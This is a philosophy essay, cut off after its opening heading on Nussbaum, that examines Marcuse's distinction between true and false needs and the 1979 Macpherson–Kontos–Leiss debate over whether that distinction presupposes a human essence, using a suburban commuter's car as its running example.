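# Whether true needs can be told from false ones without a prior theory of human nature

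## What the question asks

In social philosophy, a false need is one that a person feels although satisfying it does not serve them. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse made the term famous in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964). He argued that rich industrial societies keep their members content and compliant by instilling needs in them, and that people who satisfy these needs help to prolong toil they could otherwise escape. The idea is plausible, since most people can think of something they once could not do without and were later glad to lose. It is harder to apply to someone else, because anyone who calls another person's need false claims to know what would truly serve that person. This looks like a claim about human nature, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone can tell true needs from false ones without making such a claim.

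A commuter might say that she needs a car. She lives in a suburb thirty kilometres from her office, and the last bus leaves before her working day ends. She bought a new car on credit, likes driving it, and spends two hours a day in traffic. Marcuse had people like her in mind when he complained that they "find their soul in their automobile". The Canadian political theorist C.B. Macpherson (1979) took a milder view of such cases in *Second and Third Thoughts on Needs and Wants*. In his view, as a city spreads, transport to and from work becomes a real requirement of living there, much as sewers did in crowded towns.

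Whether she is right depends partly on the meanings of four words that people often use interchangeably. A need is something a person must have for some end or, in the strong sense, to avoid serious harm. A want is something a person desires, whether or not it does them good. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, which people show in their choices or state in words. A person's interest is what actually benefits them, whether or not they want it. The commuter wants a new car rather than a second-hand one. She prefers driving to taking the bus, and might still prefer it if buses ran all night. She needs at least some way of reaching the office. Her interest may lie in something she has never asked for, such as a railway line or a job nearer home.

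People can want things they don't need, and the reverse also happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of young children, who often refuse the food they need. In *Knowledge of Need*, McLeod (2011) argues against the view, common among philosophers who have written on the matter, that people can know their needs by feeling them. If he is wrong, and feeling a need means knowing that one has it, then nobody has false needs and the question of how to identify them does not arise.

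Writers on need often separate a need from its satisfiers, the particular things that meet it in a given place, and this distinction settles part of the dispute. Recreation is a need that music meets for some people and only mountain walking meets for others. The commuter's car is a satisfier of the need for transport. A critic can therefore accept the need but object to the car, because a train would meet the commuter's need at less cost. Marcuse would go further and ask why she has to travel thirty kilometres to earn a living.

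### What the car is for

Many statements of need are incomplete. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer might be that she wants to avoid sunburn. Philosophers call such statements elliptical and write the full form as "A needs X in order to Y", where A is the person, X the thing needed and Y the end. A commuter needs a car to reach the office, needs to reach the office to keep her job, and needs the job to pay for food and rent.

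The British political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that if every need serves some end Y, then only Y matters morally, and the word "need" adds nothing. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. Barry admitted that in some core cases the context limits Y to a narrow range, such as health. But he held that need is still derivative, and that "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

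On Barry's view, to say that someone's need for X as a means to Y is false must be shorthand for one of two complaints: either X does not lead to Y, or Y is not worth having. The first complaint is a matter of ordinary fact and requires no view of human nature. For example, a commuter might think she needs a car to get to work quickly because she has never checked that the train is faster. Marcuse mostly makes the second complaint, which is harder to support.

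Barry's critics deny that all needs work in this way. David Wiggins, another British philosopher, distinguishes an instrumental sense of "need", in which the purpose, Y, can be almost anything, from a categorical sense, in which the meaning of the word fixes the purpose. People categorically need whatever they must have to avoid harm. For example, anyone who understands what babies and nappies are already knows what a baby needs a clean nappy for.

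McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, grants that everything needed may be needed for something. He argues that it does not follow that every need depends on somebody's purpose, because a thing can be needed for an outcome as well as for a goal. A plant has no goals, but it can be harmed, and it has needs whether or not anyone cares what happens to it.

McLeod seems right about the logic, but his point does less to settle disputes about false needs. Somebody still has to determine what harms a person, and harm is easier to identify in a plant than in a commuter who enjoys her drive. Judging whether her need for a car is false requires an account of harm, whether avoiding harm is part of the meaning of "need" or a further end. Barry's objection is useful even to those who reject it as a theory of need, because they can still look for the Y in any charge of false need, and then for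 whatever supports it.

### Marcuse's five tests

Marcuse draws his distinction in a few paragraphs of his first chapter. He holds that society has always preconditioned human needs beyond the biological level. Whether people come to regard something as a need depends on whether it is useful to the prevailing institutions and interests. There is no earlier, unspoiled set of needs to return to. He then defines false needs as those "superimposed upon the individual by particular social interests in his repression", and in the same sentence describes them as the needs that perpetuate toil, aggressiveness, misery and injustice. This definition contains two tests, one of a need's origin and one of its effects.

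Under the origin test, a need is false if it came to a person from outside, through an interest in holding that person down. Marcuse insists that such a need stays false however fully the person identifies with it. He cannot mean that every need with a social origin is false, since he has just said that all needs above the biological level have one. He even adds that liberation replaces one system of preconditioning with another. So whether a need is false must depend on the particular interest behind it.

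Under the effect test, whether a need is false depends on what satisfying it perpetuates, even if the person enjoys the satisfaction. If someone's happiness stops them, or other people, from recognising what is wrong with the society and taking the chance to cure it, the result is what Marcuse calls "euphoria in unhappiness". He counts as false most of the prevailing needs to relax, to have fun and to consume as the advertisements suggest. He also considers the misery of others who suffer for the happy individual's satisfaction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a false need is bad for the person who has it. A need might serve its owner very well and still perpetuate injustice to somebody else, unless one adds that a less unjust society would serve the owner better.

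The next step is a test of vital needs, under which only nourishment, clothing and lodging "at the attainable level of culture" have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. The word "attainable" ties the standard to what a society could provide, which may be much more than it does provide. The test identifies some needs as true and leaves the rest undecided. A need for music, for example, is not vital, but nothing in this part of the passage implies that it is false.

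Marcuse next turns to standards of priority, which refer to the optimal development of the individual, and of all individuals, given the best use of the material and intellectual resources available. This development test ranks needs against one another, whereas the origin and effect tests sort them into two classes. He claims a kind of objectivity for it, saying that the resources are calculable and that the universal satisfaction of vital needs, followed by the gradual relief of toil and poverty, is a universally valid standard. But two planners could agree about every available resource and still disagree about whether a well-developed person is contemplative or busy, and calculating the resources would not settle their disagreement. If a theory of human nature enters Marcuse's passage anywhere, it most likely enters here.

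The last issue is who decides which needs are true. Marcuse holds that individuals must decide for themselves, but "only in the last analysis", when they are free to give their own answer. While others indoctrinate and manipulate them, down to their instincts, their answer does not count as theirs. He also rejects as reprehensible any tribunal that would answer for them. For now, then, the people concerned cannot answer and nobody else may. Some critics doubt that Marcuse himself avoids answering for them. In *Sui paradossi della critica esterna*, for example, Solinas finds a paternalistic drift in the theory.

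### Why the tests disagree about the car

The commuter's car gets a different hearing under each test.

Its origin is mixed. Developers put the houses in one place and employers put the offices in another, so she needed transport whether or not an advertisement ever reached her. She had no control over this, which fits Marcuse's description of needs that external powers determine. Yet the developers were probably trying to sell houses, which is not plainly an interest in anyone's repression. Her taste for a new model with more power than she can use is a better candidate for a false need. Marcuse describes a driver who enjoys the beauty and convenience of a new car, then notices that it will soon need repair, that its size is idiotic and that there is nowhere to park, and ends by thinking of the big three car corporations that decided how it looks. The car is still convenient after the driver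 has thought of all this.

The effect test gives opposite answers depending on what one holds fixed. If she alone sells her car tomorrow, she loses her job and is immediately miserable. But when a million commuters have the same need, their instalments keep them working longer hours, and their demand for roads keeps planners building more. Her own purchase makes almost no difference to this pattern. A critic who calls her need false on these grounds is judging a pattern she belongs to, and she could agree with the criticism completely and still have to drive to work.

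The development test requires knowing what else the society could build. If the steel, land and labour now used for cars could carry everyone to work by rail in half the time, the woman's need for a car ranks low. In thinly settled country, where a railway would consume far more than it gave back, the same need ranks high, although nothing about the woman or the car is different.

A car is not food, clothing or shelter, so it is not on Marcuse's list of vital needs. But in some suburbs, a person cannot earn the money for food or shelter without one. Marcuse does not settle whether the claim of a vital need extends to the means of meeting it. If it does, the need for a car has an unqualified claim to be met in those suburbs but not in a city with good trains.

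Nobody knows what she would answer if she were free. She might be glad to be rid of the traffic, or she might keep the car because she likes to drive alone with the radio on. Under the free-answer test, her present "yes" does not establish whether the need is true or false.

A defender of Marcuse could reply that he never meant these as rival tests. Optimal development is the standard, vital needs are its minimum, and free individuals apply it, while origin and effect explain how a society comes to fall short. This reading is fair to the text and removes some of the conflict, but not all of it. Free people might consider the trains, weigh the toil that cars require, and still choose the cars. Marcuse would then have to say either that their choice makes the need true, which means optimal development was never the standard, or that they are wrong, which means they never had the final say.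 He also seems to find the distinction hard to make in practice. In the same chapter he asks whether one can really distinguish the automobile as nuisance from the automobile as convenience, and says that under present conditions the difference between social and individual needs appears purely theoretical.

### Three meanings of "a theory of human nature"

People who ask whether such tests presuppose a theory of human nature can have quite different things in mind.

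They may mean an essence claim, a claim about what human beings essentially are and are for. Alkis Kontos (1979), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, defines the human essence as a set of essential attributes that make someone a member of the human species, and he treats these attributes as capacities that people realise by using them. He reads both Marcuse and Macpherson as holding that the human essence is free, creative activity. If they are right, two hours a day in traffic may deprive the commuter of something important even if she is healthy, cheerful and solvent. Contrary behaviour does not refute a claim of this kind. If hardly anyone turned out to engage in free, creative activity, Kontos would take this to show how thoroughly society denies people their essence.

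An empirical claim about humans is more modest than an essence claim. It is a generalisation about what people require or how they respond, such as that people need sleep or that long daily drives damage health. If studies found that such drives did no damage, anyone relying on that claim would have to give it up. Wiggins's account of basic needs rests partly on empirical claims, since he counts a need as basic when it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or a fact about the human constitution. Empirical claims are not always easy to tell from essence claims. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, warns that the more empirical content theorists put into an account of needs, the more they risk presenting their own culture's idea of the good as an objective need.

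The phrase can also refer to a model of the chooser, an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they really prefer. An economist who sees the commuter buy a car may conclude that she prefers it to the alternatives on offer. That follows only if she tends to choose what she prefers, given what she knows. If she bought the car out of habit, or because the salesman wore her down, the purchase is weak evidence of her preference. No one can infer a preference from a purchase without some model of this kind. The model is an assumption about human beings, even though it involves no view about what people are for and need not mention their health.

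Any of these can be prior or not. A theory is prior when someone settles it before examining the needs in question and then uses it to judge them. It is not prior when someone arrives at it by examining needs, along with whatever else bears on them. The difference lies in the order of justification. Kontos himself denies that an essence claim has to be a priori, and says that philosophers must work it out from within history. An empirical claim can also be prior in the objectionable sense, if someone assumes that all people want comfort without checking.

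Inquiry into human nature can be circular. History, as Kontos observes, contains cruelty and generosity, war and peace, and anyone who draws a picture of human nature from it has to select. If manipulation has shaped many of the needs that people feel, an inquirer who wants to learn what humans are from what they need must first set the manipulated needs aside, which already requires a way of telling true needs from false ones. An inquirer can avoid this circle by using evidence other than felt needs, such as rates of illness or what commuters do in the years after a railway opens. But anyone who claims to have reached an account of human nature by inquiry still has to explain how the inquiry got started.

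Marcuse writes in his introduction that critical theory begins from the judgment that human life is worth living, or can be and ought to be made so. He calls this the a priori of social theory. He adds a second judgment, that a given society contains specific possibilities for improving life and specific ways of realising them. The first judgment is prior, but it is a value judgment and doesn't describe people, so it isn't a theory of human nature in any of these senses. The second concerns a particular society, and evidence bears on it. It is still unclear whether anyone can get from these two judgments to a verdict on the commuter's car without describing the commuter.

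### What would count as doing without one

To draw the distinction Marcuse wanted, a test must be able to classify as false a need that somebody actually feels, and it must do so on grounds related to whether satisfying the need serves that person. A rule that every felt need is true fails the first condition and a coin toss fails the second, though neither requires any theory. The test must also be usable before society has become perfect, or it will never apply to anyone now alive.

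Given a test that does this much, one can write out the steps that lead to its verdict and look for a theory of human nature among the premises. Macpherson describes two opposed essence claims, one that man is an infinite consumer and appropriator, the other that man is a being who exerts and develops human capacities. If the test's premises are vague, one can add each claim to them in turn and see whether the verdict on the car changes. Under the first claim, optimal development plausibly includes a newer car every few years, while under the second, the hours in traffic look like waste. A verdict that changes in this way had an essence claim among its premises, even if nobody wrote it down. The verdict that the commuter needs food is the same under both claims. This is evidence that it doesn't depend on a theory of human nature, but not proof, because there are other theories to try, such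 as the ascetic view Kontos mentions, which rejects possessions and technology alike.

Success also comes in degrees. The strictest standard would allow a test no essence claim, no empirical claim about humans and no model of the chooser. Hardly any test could meet it, since even the judgment that people need food rests on a fact about human bodies. A more reasonable standard would rule out essence claims but allow empirical claims and models of the chooser, as long as they are stated openly and stay open to correction. Kontos thought even this was impossible, because every claim about what people truly need presupposes some view of their essence. He, Macpherson and Leiss disputed this point in *Ontology and the "Civilizing Moment" of Capital* (1979), where they argued over whether the distinction between true and false needs was worth keeping.

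## Macpherson, Kontos and Leiss on whether needs presuppose a human essence

In 1979 the Canadian Journal of Political and Social Theory published revised versions of papers that Macpherson, Kontos and Leiss had given at a conference on Marxism in San Francisco the year before. Kontos's paper relies on Macpherson and Marcuse. Marcuse was apparently there too, since Leiss complained that Kontos had wrapped himself in the mantles of two great thinkers who were both present. None of the three defended consumer society, but they disagreed about what a critic of it has to claim about human beings. Kontos thought a critic could not avoid making a claim about the human essence. Macpherson agreed, and tried to say more exactly which needs are false. Leiss was willing to grant the claim for the sake of argument, but doubted that much followed from it.

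### Macpherson's four traditions

The dispute goes back to Macpherson's essay "Needs and Wants: an Ontological or Historical Problem?", the second chapter of Fitzgerald's *Human Needs and Politics* (1977). This account follows Kontos's summary of the essay in his own paper. Macpherson asked whether people's needs come from what human beings essentially are (the "ontological" view) or from what history has made of them, and he answered that both matter. He reached this answer by examining four traditions in modern political thought, each with its own view of needs and a corresponding claim about the human essence.

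In Rousseau's story, natural man has a few simple physical needs, and history adds artificial ones until the whole set degenerates. As Macpherson explains in his 1979 paper, people come to desire more comforts as techniques of production improve, and a comfort becomes a real need once it is more painful to be without it than pleasant to have it. A driver may stop noticing her heated seat after a month and still hate to give it up. Rousseau thought that people could gratify so many new desires only by dominating others, so the growth of needs left everyone less free. Macpherson admired this insight but rejected Rousseau's glorification of natural needs, because it makes nature a standard outside history. A better contrast, in Kontos's summary, is between needs that people develop freely and needs "imposed by a predatory culture".

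The liberal individualists, mainly the classical political economists and the Utilitarians, held that everyone's needs increase naturally and without limit, and they welcomed the increase. Macpherson objected that they accepted the capitalist market as given and so had no way to rank one need above another, even the need for a first car above the need for a fourth.

Ethical liberals such as J.S. Mill, T.H. Green and L.T. Hobhouse reintroduced distinctions of quality among needs. They saw man as exerting and developing his capacities, and they recognised intellectual, moral and aesthetic needs. Macpherson shared this view of man, but thought they overlooked the market's part in producing the needs they deplored.

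Macpherson thought Marx had put the two halves together. For Marx, the truly human need is to creatively transform nature, oneself and one's relations with other people, and a society of possessive, alienated individuals frustrates that need. Others drew on Marx for this too. Chitty recalls in *The Early Marx on Needs* that when Marx's early writings first became widely available, readers often based a critique of capitalism's false needs on them.

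Macpherson also liked that Marx didn't rank needs. The psychologist Abraham Maslow had arranged needs in a hierarchy, with bodily needs at the bottom and self-actualisation at the top, and Macpherson objected that any such ranking postulates an unchanging human nature. This objection seems hasty, because a ranking can be an empirical claim about which needs people attend to first, and Maslow could have revised his if he had found that people regularly went hungry for the sake of esteem. Two years later, Macpherson himself listed air, water, food and shelter as needs that do not change over time.

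This objection does not defeat his main thesis. A critic who relied on a claim about human essence and ignored history would have to judge a medieval village and a modern suburb by one fixed list of needs. With history alone, a critic could report that nobody needed a car in 1850 and that many people do now, but could not say whether the change was for the better. For Macpherson, the idea of free, creative activity makes that judgment possible, because he uses it to measure how humanly appropriate a development is.

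Macpherson's best-known work, on Hobbes, shows how an idea of human nature can go wrong. He argued that Hobbes accurately observed how people behaved in the established market society of his own England, then mistook that behavior for human nature. Macpherson might have made a similar mistake in seeing humans as developers of their capacities, since that description may fit university professors like himself better than people in general.

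### Kontos's argument, premise by premise

Kontos agrees with Macpherson that needs presuppose a claim about human essence. If anything, he would put it more strongly, calling such claims indispensable where Macpherson calls them necessary.

He starts from the premise that needs and essence imply each other. Anyone who calls certain needs truly human is already saying something about what human beings are, and anyone who knows what human beings essentially are must know something about what they need. He compares trying to separate the two to trying to imagine a face without features.

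The comparison doesn't establish the premise, which is far more plausible for some needs than for others. A doctor who says that a child needs iodine relies on facts about the thyroid gland, not on a view of what children are for. Kontos would reply that nobody can isolate the survival part of a need, even for purposes of analysis, because people always meet their needs in some culture's way. Food and sex would both be poor things if people reduced them to their biological function. He is right about that, but cultures differ mostly in the satisfier. Children in Toronto and Lima need the same iodine but get it from different dishes. So the premise fails for plain bodily needs, and Kontos has to rest his case on needs that go beyond them, which are admittedly the ones people argue about.

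Kontos also suspects that writers who disown essence claims make them anyway. Hannah Arendt thought that we cannot know human nature and it probably does not exist. Kontos replies that her study of the human condition begins from three categories, labour, work and action, that are "implicitly ontological", and adds that the same applies to everyone. If every general category for describing human life counts as an essence claim, then certainly no social critic can do without one. But so broad a definition weakens his thesis, because "people labour" is an empirical claim that someone can accept without believing that labour is what people are for.

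Kontos's next premise is that we cannot tell the human from the inhuman by history alone. The records of a slave-owning society include the masters' banquets and the slaves' rations, and a reader who calls one of these a fit life for a human being is using a standard that did not come from the records. This convincingly shows that the critic needs some standard, but that standard might be a value judgment, for instance that avoidable suffering is bad. Kontos needs a further argument to show that the standard must be a view of the human essence, and he doesn't clearly supply one.

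He does suggest looking for the essence in people's values, which often go beyond the society that produced them, a point he borrows from Marcuse. Loyalty served the feudal hierarchy, yet it would be nonsense to call Tristan and Percival merely knights and vassals. Liberty and equality suited an economy of competition and wage labour, but they also gave people the idea of a better one. He adds signs of unhappiness, such as anxiety, loneliness and troubled sleep, among people who are supposed to be content. He admits that such evidence, even taken together, does not prove that the human essence is free, creative activity. An ascetic could attribute the same unhappiness to wanting too much.

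The last premise is that the human essence is free, creative activity. Kontos compares this essence to artistic talent, which people know only through performances and which no performance exhausts. He does not treat it as a fixed end that a person grows into, as a seed grows into a tree. Like Marx, Marcuse and Macpherson, he refuses to say in advance what free people would do. He argues that one can value intelligence without being able to write down other people's intelligent thoughts.

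But the less he says about what a free life contains, the fewer needs he can condemn. Gardening, politics and rebuilding an old engine might all count as free, creative activity, and so might driving. To judge any particular need, he has to identify instead what denies people their freedom.

### Why the slave has no false needs

Kontos thinks that people can lose their freedom in two ways, which Marcuse ran together. Under oppression, someone restricts another person's life by force, and the victim feels it. Slaves may believe that their masters are superior beings or that the gods ordained their condition, and they may see no alternative to it, but Kontos holds that nobody can make them experience it as pleasant. Under domination, people are denied a fulfilment that is within reach, and those in charge deliberately hide this possibility from them. They take the existing order to be natural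 and rational and adjust their goals to it. Kontos attributes false needs to these people, who appear to be free agents, rather than to slaves.

The contrast challenges the liberal definition of freedom, which Torgerson (1978), in *Domination and Liberatory Politics*, describes as the absence of overt oppression. On this definition, a person is free to the extent that she can follow the desires she feels, so the commuter, who likes her car and chose it herself, has no grounds for complaint. Kontos can reply that if she were dominated, we would expect her to like it.

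It is also what one would expect if the car suited her. The contrast between oppression and domination explains why Kontos thinks an essence claim is indispensable. A visitor could discover oppression by asking the slaves how they feel, but the dominated would say they are fine. To detect domination, the visitor would have to know which capacities their society stops them from fulfilling, and Kontos identifies these capacities with the human essence. His definition of domination therefore includes an essence claim, and anyone who uses it to find false needs has already assumed a human essence.

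Kontos sets two other conditions, both matters of fact. Domination is possible only in advanced industrial societies, where people could reorganise production to conquer scarcity. A poor society that shares its hardship fairly isn't dominated, though it isn't free either. On Kontos's reading of Marcuse, necessary work never disappears, but a society can lighten it. Marcuse calls the restraint people suffer beyond what civilised life requires "surplus-repression". If good trains would take the commuter to her office in twenty minutes, most of her time in traffic is surplus, and a transport engineer could work that out without any view of her essence.

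The other condition is that somebody hides the alternative on purpose. This is harder to show in her case, since the developers and employers may not have meant to hide anything. If they didn't, her drive is unnecessarily long, but she isn't dominated in Kontos's sense and her need for the car isn't false.

### What Macpherson had left unproved

Kontos shares Macpherson's conclusion but criticizes, among other things, his vocabulary. In 1977 Macpherson had discussed the distinction between needs, as necessary to sustain life, and wants, as merely gratifying. He called it insular, because it has no equivalent in French or German, and ideological, because among political traditions only liberalism comes close to drawing it. He proposed to reject the distinction but went on using it. Kontos wants to drop it because it encourages people to treat survival and the quality of life as separate questions.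 He would instead distinguish truly human needs from false ones.

The other criticism is more fundamental. Macpherson considered two claims about the human essence, that man is an infinite consumer and that man is a developer of his capacities, and gave reasons for rejecting the first. Kontos answers that this doesn't prove the second, because there are other possibilities, such as man as an ascetic. Macpherson's argument works only in a debate between liberals and democrats who already agree that one of the two claims must be right.

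Kontos also found something odd in how Macpherson discarded the idea of humans as consumers. Macpherson held that claims about the human essence are partly value judgments, and that we may drop one when it conflicts with "new value judgments about newly possible human goals". Kontos thought this was ambiguous, since nobody would have to drop a valid postulate. The difficulty may be more serious. If new value judgments can overturn an essence claim, they already provide the standard that the essence claim was supposed to provide. A critic could start from the judgment that people ought to have the chance to develop their abilities and apply it directly to the suburb, without relying on a human essence. Kontos saw that essence claims need independent grounds, and admitted that he had only begun to look for them. Later defenders of Macpherson's view of human nature have tried to supply some.

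### Three definitions of need

Macpherson readily conceded the point about vocabulary. He explained that he had kept the words "needs" and "wants" because he was writing for English-speaking liberals who were used to them. He then considered whether the distinction might help to describe change, since some wants turn into needs, as sewers and transport did when cities grew. But he decided that "some wants become needs" means no more than "needs change and increase", and he proposed three definitions of need instead.

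Narrowly defined, needs are whatever keeps people alive, and Macpherson considered these unchanging. On the intermediate definition, needs are what people must have to be efficient workers, so they change with the work. Farm labourers who hedged and ploughed had simpler needs than factory hands or air traffic controllers, who require more complex food and drink and, Macpherson says, sedatives or some other release from tension. The broad definition starts from the humanist assumption that individuals ought to be able to use and develop their human capacities. It includes whatever this requires, as far as existing technology, fully used, could provide it.

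Sewers don't fit this scheme neatly. Macpherson says that they became necessary for life, which would make them a narrow need, but he also says that narrow needs never change. The difficulty disappears if the unchanging need is for clean water and protection from disease, and sewers satisfy that need in a crowded city.

Macpherson thinks that true and false needs can be told apart only on the broad definition, and he has a good case. The narrow definition covers needs such as air, which nobody is wrong to have, so it includes no false needs. The intermediate definition judges needs by what people's work requires. If controllers can't do their job without sedatives, they need sedatives, and the definition gives no way to question whether the job should be like that. The broad definition does, because it compares what people require now with what they would require in a society that made full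 use of its technology for their development.

Macpherson's humanist assumption is an "ought", so he might call it a value judgment and deny that it describes a human essence. But people have the capacity to humiliate each other as well as to compose music, and Macpherson doesn't want society to develop every capacity. He needs a way to choose among them, whether an essence claim or a further value judgment, before his broad definition can yield a list of needs.

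Macpherson was less accommodating about the ascetic. He granted that there had been other claims about the human essence in the past, but he could not see any important school of his own time that fell outside his two. He considered Marx, anarchists, Maoists, the libertarians Robert Nozick and Milton Friedman, and the followers of Leo Strauss. Even if this survey is right, it shows only what people then believed, and both views could still be mistaken.

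It may also be wrong about which accounts of human nature were available. Leiss (1978), in *Needs, Exchanges and the Fetishism of Objects*, had just suggested, perhaps jokingly, that anyone seeking the human essence should consider *homo mercator*, man the trader, since everyone takes part in some kind of exchange. He took more seriously the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea that people are driven by emulation. They want to rank well against their neighbours, so they adjust to each new level of wealth and become dissatisfied again. Such a person wants a bigger car because of the car next door. This differs from an unlimited appetite for goods as such, and it has little to do with developing one's capacities.

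### What makes a need false

Macpherson ends his paper with a criterion for telling true needs from false ones. Needs are false if relations of production that require domination impose them, and people could reach a civilised level of needs without domination. They are true if production could meet them with existing technology, were people to organise it rationally and without class rule. He drew this from Rousseau, who saw that new needs can subject people to one another, and corrected Rousseau with Marx, who thought a return to the simple life of "the poor and undemanding man" would be a regression. On this view, more needs are harmful when they come with domination, but otherwise they can increase indefinitely as technology improves.

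The two halves of Macpherson's criterion don't divide all needs between them, though he writes as if they do. He counts a need as false because of what imposed it, and as true if a better society could meet it. Suppose that class-dominated work makes people so tense that they need sedatives. This need is false because the relations of production imposed it, but it is also true because a rational society could manufacture plenty of sedatives. Macpherson gives a better version of the criterion earlier in the same paper, where he says that falsely necessary things are those that *only* an exploitive society requires. This version solves the problem because a society with gentler work wouldn't need the sedatives, however many it could make.

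Emulation is harder for Macpherson to classify. Leiss gives the example of Ponapea, an island in Micronesia, where men competed for prestige at annual feasts by bringing enormous yams they had grown in secret, often tending them at night. Capitalists did not impose this need, and no organisation of production, however rational, could satisfy everyone's desire to have the largest yam. The need to outdo one's neighbours is therefore neither false nor true by Macpherson's criterion. He could plausibly say that capitalism takes a harmless rivalry and builds an economy on it, but he would then have to separate what capitalism added to the need from what was there before.

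According to the publisher's description of Leiss's *The Limits to Satisfaction* (1976, reissued 1988), capitalist and socialist industry have both reached a point where states justify their power by producing more commodities. If that is right, abolishing private ownership would not be enough to stop the supply of false needs. This doesn't refute Macpherson, because he objects to domination in production generally, which could also occur in a socialist ministry. But to identify true needs, he then has to estimate what people would need in a society that has never existed.

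### Leiss accepts the essence and asks what follows

Kontos and Leiss had been arguing about this since that book appeared. In what Leiss called the high-intensity market setting, goods are so numerous and change so quickly that shoppers cannot learn enough about them to judge which would satisfy which need. He thought this left people confused about what they wanted, but he declined to call their needs false. Kontos, who saw this confusion as domination, objected in a review that nobody can criticise consumer behaviour without a normative framework based on an account of the human essence in history.

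Leiss (1977) replied in *an ontology of stoned concepts*, published in the Canadian Journal of Political and Social Theory. He said that his rejection of the distinction between true and false needs was provisional, and that he wanted to see whether critics would do better with a different line of argument. He also admitted to an essence claim of his own, or something like one, based on "the somewhat dubious values of stability and clarity", and said that he couldn't resolve the difficulty to his own satisfaction.

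Leiss may have conceded too much. He set out to explain why the market prevents people from achieving some of the objectives they value most. Stability and clarity matter to almost anyone with objectives, because people struggle to pursue what they want when they can't tell what it is. A critic who judges people's purchases by their own aims needs to know only what those people want and whether the goods help, not what human beings are for. Leiss did go on to ask whether there was also a measure outside the process. Kontos was sure there was, and in 1979 he claimed that Leiss was himself relying on an unacknowledged idea of human essence, in which human beings are in balance with the rest of nature.

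In his 1979 reply, Leiss accepted for the sake of argument that free, creative activity is the human essence, and tried to show how little anyone could do with this postulate. He noted that reasonable people disagree about the human essence and are unlikely ever to settle the question. But even those who agree about it may disagree about politics. Given suitable assumptions, the postulate is consistent with a liberal's claim that reforming capitalism step by step is the best way to free people's creative powers, and with a revolutionary communist's claim that revolution is.

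Leiss then used Marx to push the point further. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx wrote of the "civilizing moment" of capital, meaning that capital frees people from the limited needs of earlier societies. Leiss suggested that capital may not have finished doing this. Someone could then accept everything Marx says and conclude that the further growth of capital is the best available way to promote the human essence. Leiss called this position extremely dubious and insisted only that it is consistent with Marx's assumptions.

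Ronald Perrin, who disagreed with Leiss on other matters, gave an example of the same difficulty in the conference's opening paper, published in the Canadian Journal of Political and Social Theory. He asked how to tell true needs from false ones when elderly homeowners need relief from property tax and poor people need the services that the tax pays for. Knowing that both groups are essentially free and creative doesn't help much.

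### How much of this Kontos can answer

The easiest of Leiss's points for Kontos to answer is that people disagree about the human essence. Kontos had already written that he neither expected unanimity nor regarded it as a test of truth. People disagree about plenty of questions that have a right answer. But their disagreement still matters to a critic who has to tell someone that her need is false, because she can reasonably reply that she doesn't share the critic's view of the human essence.

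Kontos also answers one of Leiss's sharper questions, which is why man the appropriator should contradict man the developer of his powers. Kontos explains that unlimited appropriation extends to land and capital as well as consumer goods. Under capitalism some people end up owning all the land and capital, and the rest lose their own means of labour and so the chance to develop their powers on their own terms. This reason is open to dispute, but Kontos's paper has no comparable answer to Leiss's other questions, whether people would have to abolish market relations and whether they could.

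With the argument from reform and revolution, Leiss showed that a correct view of human nature can't by itself sort needs into true and false. This is compatible with Kontos's claim that social critics can't do without some claim about the human essence. Kontos, like Macpherson, always said that the essence has to be read together with history. A reformer and a revolutionary who share a view of the essence and agree on the goal still need facts about society to choose how to reach it. Their shared view does, however, exclude people who regard more consumption as the goal.

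Kontos's conditions for domination suggest a partial reply on the growth of capital. Capital's civilising work is over once a society is able to conquer scarcity, and he believed that advanced industrial societies had reached that point. If so, Leiss's defender of further growth is out of date. But this is an empirical claim about what farms, factories and power stations could produce under different management. Kontos asserts it without evidence, and he can't derive it from the idea of free, creative activity. Leiss wins on this point, because the two verdicts differ over that unsupported claim.

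Kontos and Leiss were closer on method than their tone suggests. Kontos accused Leiss of describing the surface of the market and mistaking it for the reality. Leiss replied that appearances are meaningful even if they aren't the whole truth, and that he didn't believe anyone yet knew the essence of capitalist society. Kontos himself wanted to treat anxiety and bad sleep as signs of domination, much as the sociologist Émile Durkheim treated suicide rates as signs of social disorder. He insisted that such figures mean nothing without interpretation. Leiss could have accepted that, and he ended by saying he didn't think the disagreement was so great.

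### Macpherson's criterion and the car

The commuter's need to get to work is true by Macpherson's criterion, because an exploitive society isn't the only kind that requires it. People would still have to travel in a classless city.

She has to drive thirty kilometres, however, because she has no land or workshop of her own and must go where employers have put the jobs. Macpherson would probably attribute this to class relations, and if a rational plan would have put homes and offices closer together, her need for such a long drive is false. But she isn't mistaken about needing the car, since she would lose her job without it. "False" here describes the arrangement that makes the car necessary, and a critic who told her that she didn't really need it would be wrong.

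Her desire to buy the new model of car on credit looks like the best example of a false need, since Macpherson says that an exploitive economy has to keep creating artificial ones. Some of that desire may come from advertising and some from a wish to keep up with the neighbours, a motive familiar to the yam growers. Only the part that a classless society would not produce is false. No one has observed such a society, so deciding how much of her desire is false depends on a guess about how people would behave in it.

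She also enjoys driving, which makes the essence claim hard to avoid. Macpherson has to decide what a rational organisation of production would provide, and the facts about steel and railways don't settle it. His term "rational" has the same weakness as "optimal" in Marcuse's development test, because its meaning depends on the essence claim behind it. An ascetic's rational society might build neither cars nor railways and encourage her to want less. Macpherson sees human beings as developers of their capacities, and someone who doesn't share that view can accept every fact he cites about the suburb and still think her need for the car is true.

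## Accounts of human nature that are not laid down in advance

Kontos thought a claim about human essence needed independent grounds, so that someone who did not already share it would have a reason to accept it. One way to look for such grounds is to make the claim a conclusion of the inquiry instead of a premise. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum tried this in her 1992 essay "Human Functioning and Social Justice". Her essentialism is "internal" because she looks for what is essential to human life in how people have understood and valued their own lives, rather than in a fact about the universe that would hold whatever anyone thought.

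Nussbaum was writing against scholars who distrusted all talk of human nature. In the essay she describes a conference at which an anthropologist regretted that smallpox vaccination had ended the Indian cult of Sittala Devi, a goddess people prayed to for protection from the disease. When someone objected that it is better to be healthy than ill, the anthropologist replied that opposing health to disease was a Western habit. Nussbaum worried that people who give up every claim about human beings also give up their grounds for objecting to a preventable death.

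### How Nussbaum builds her list

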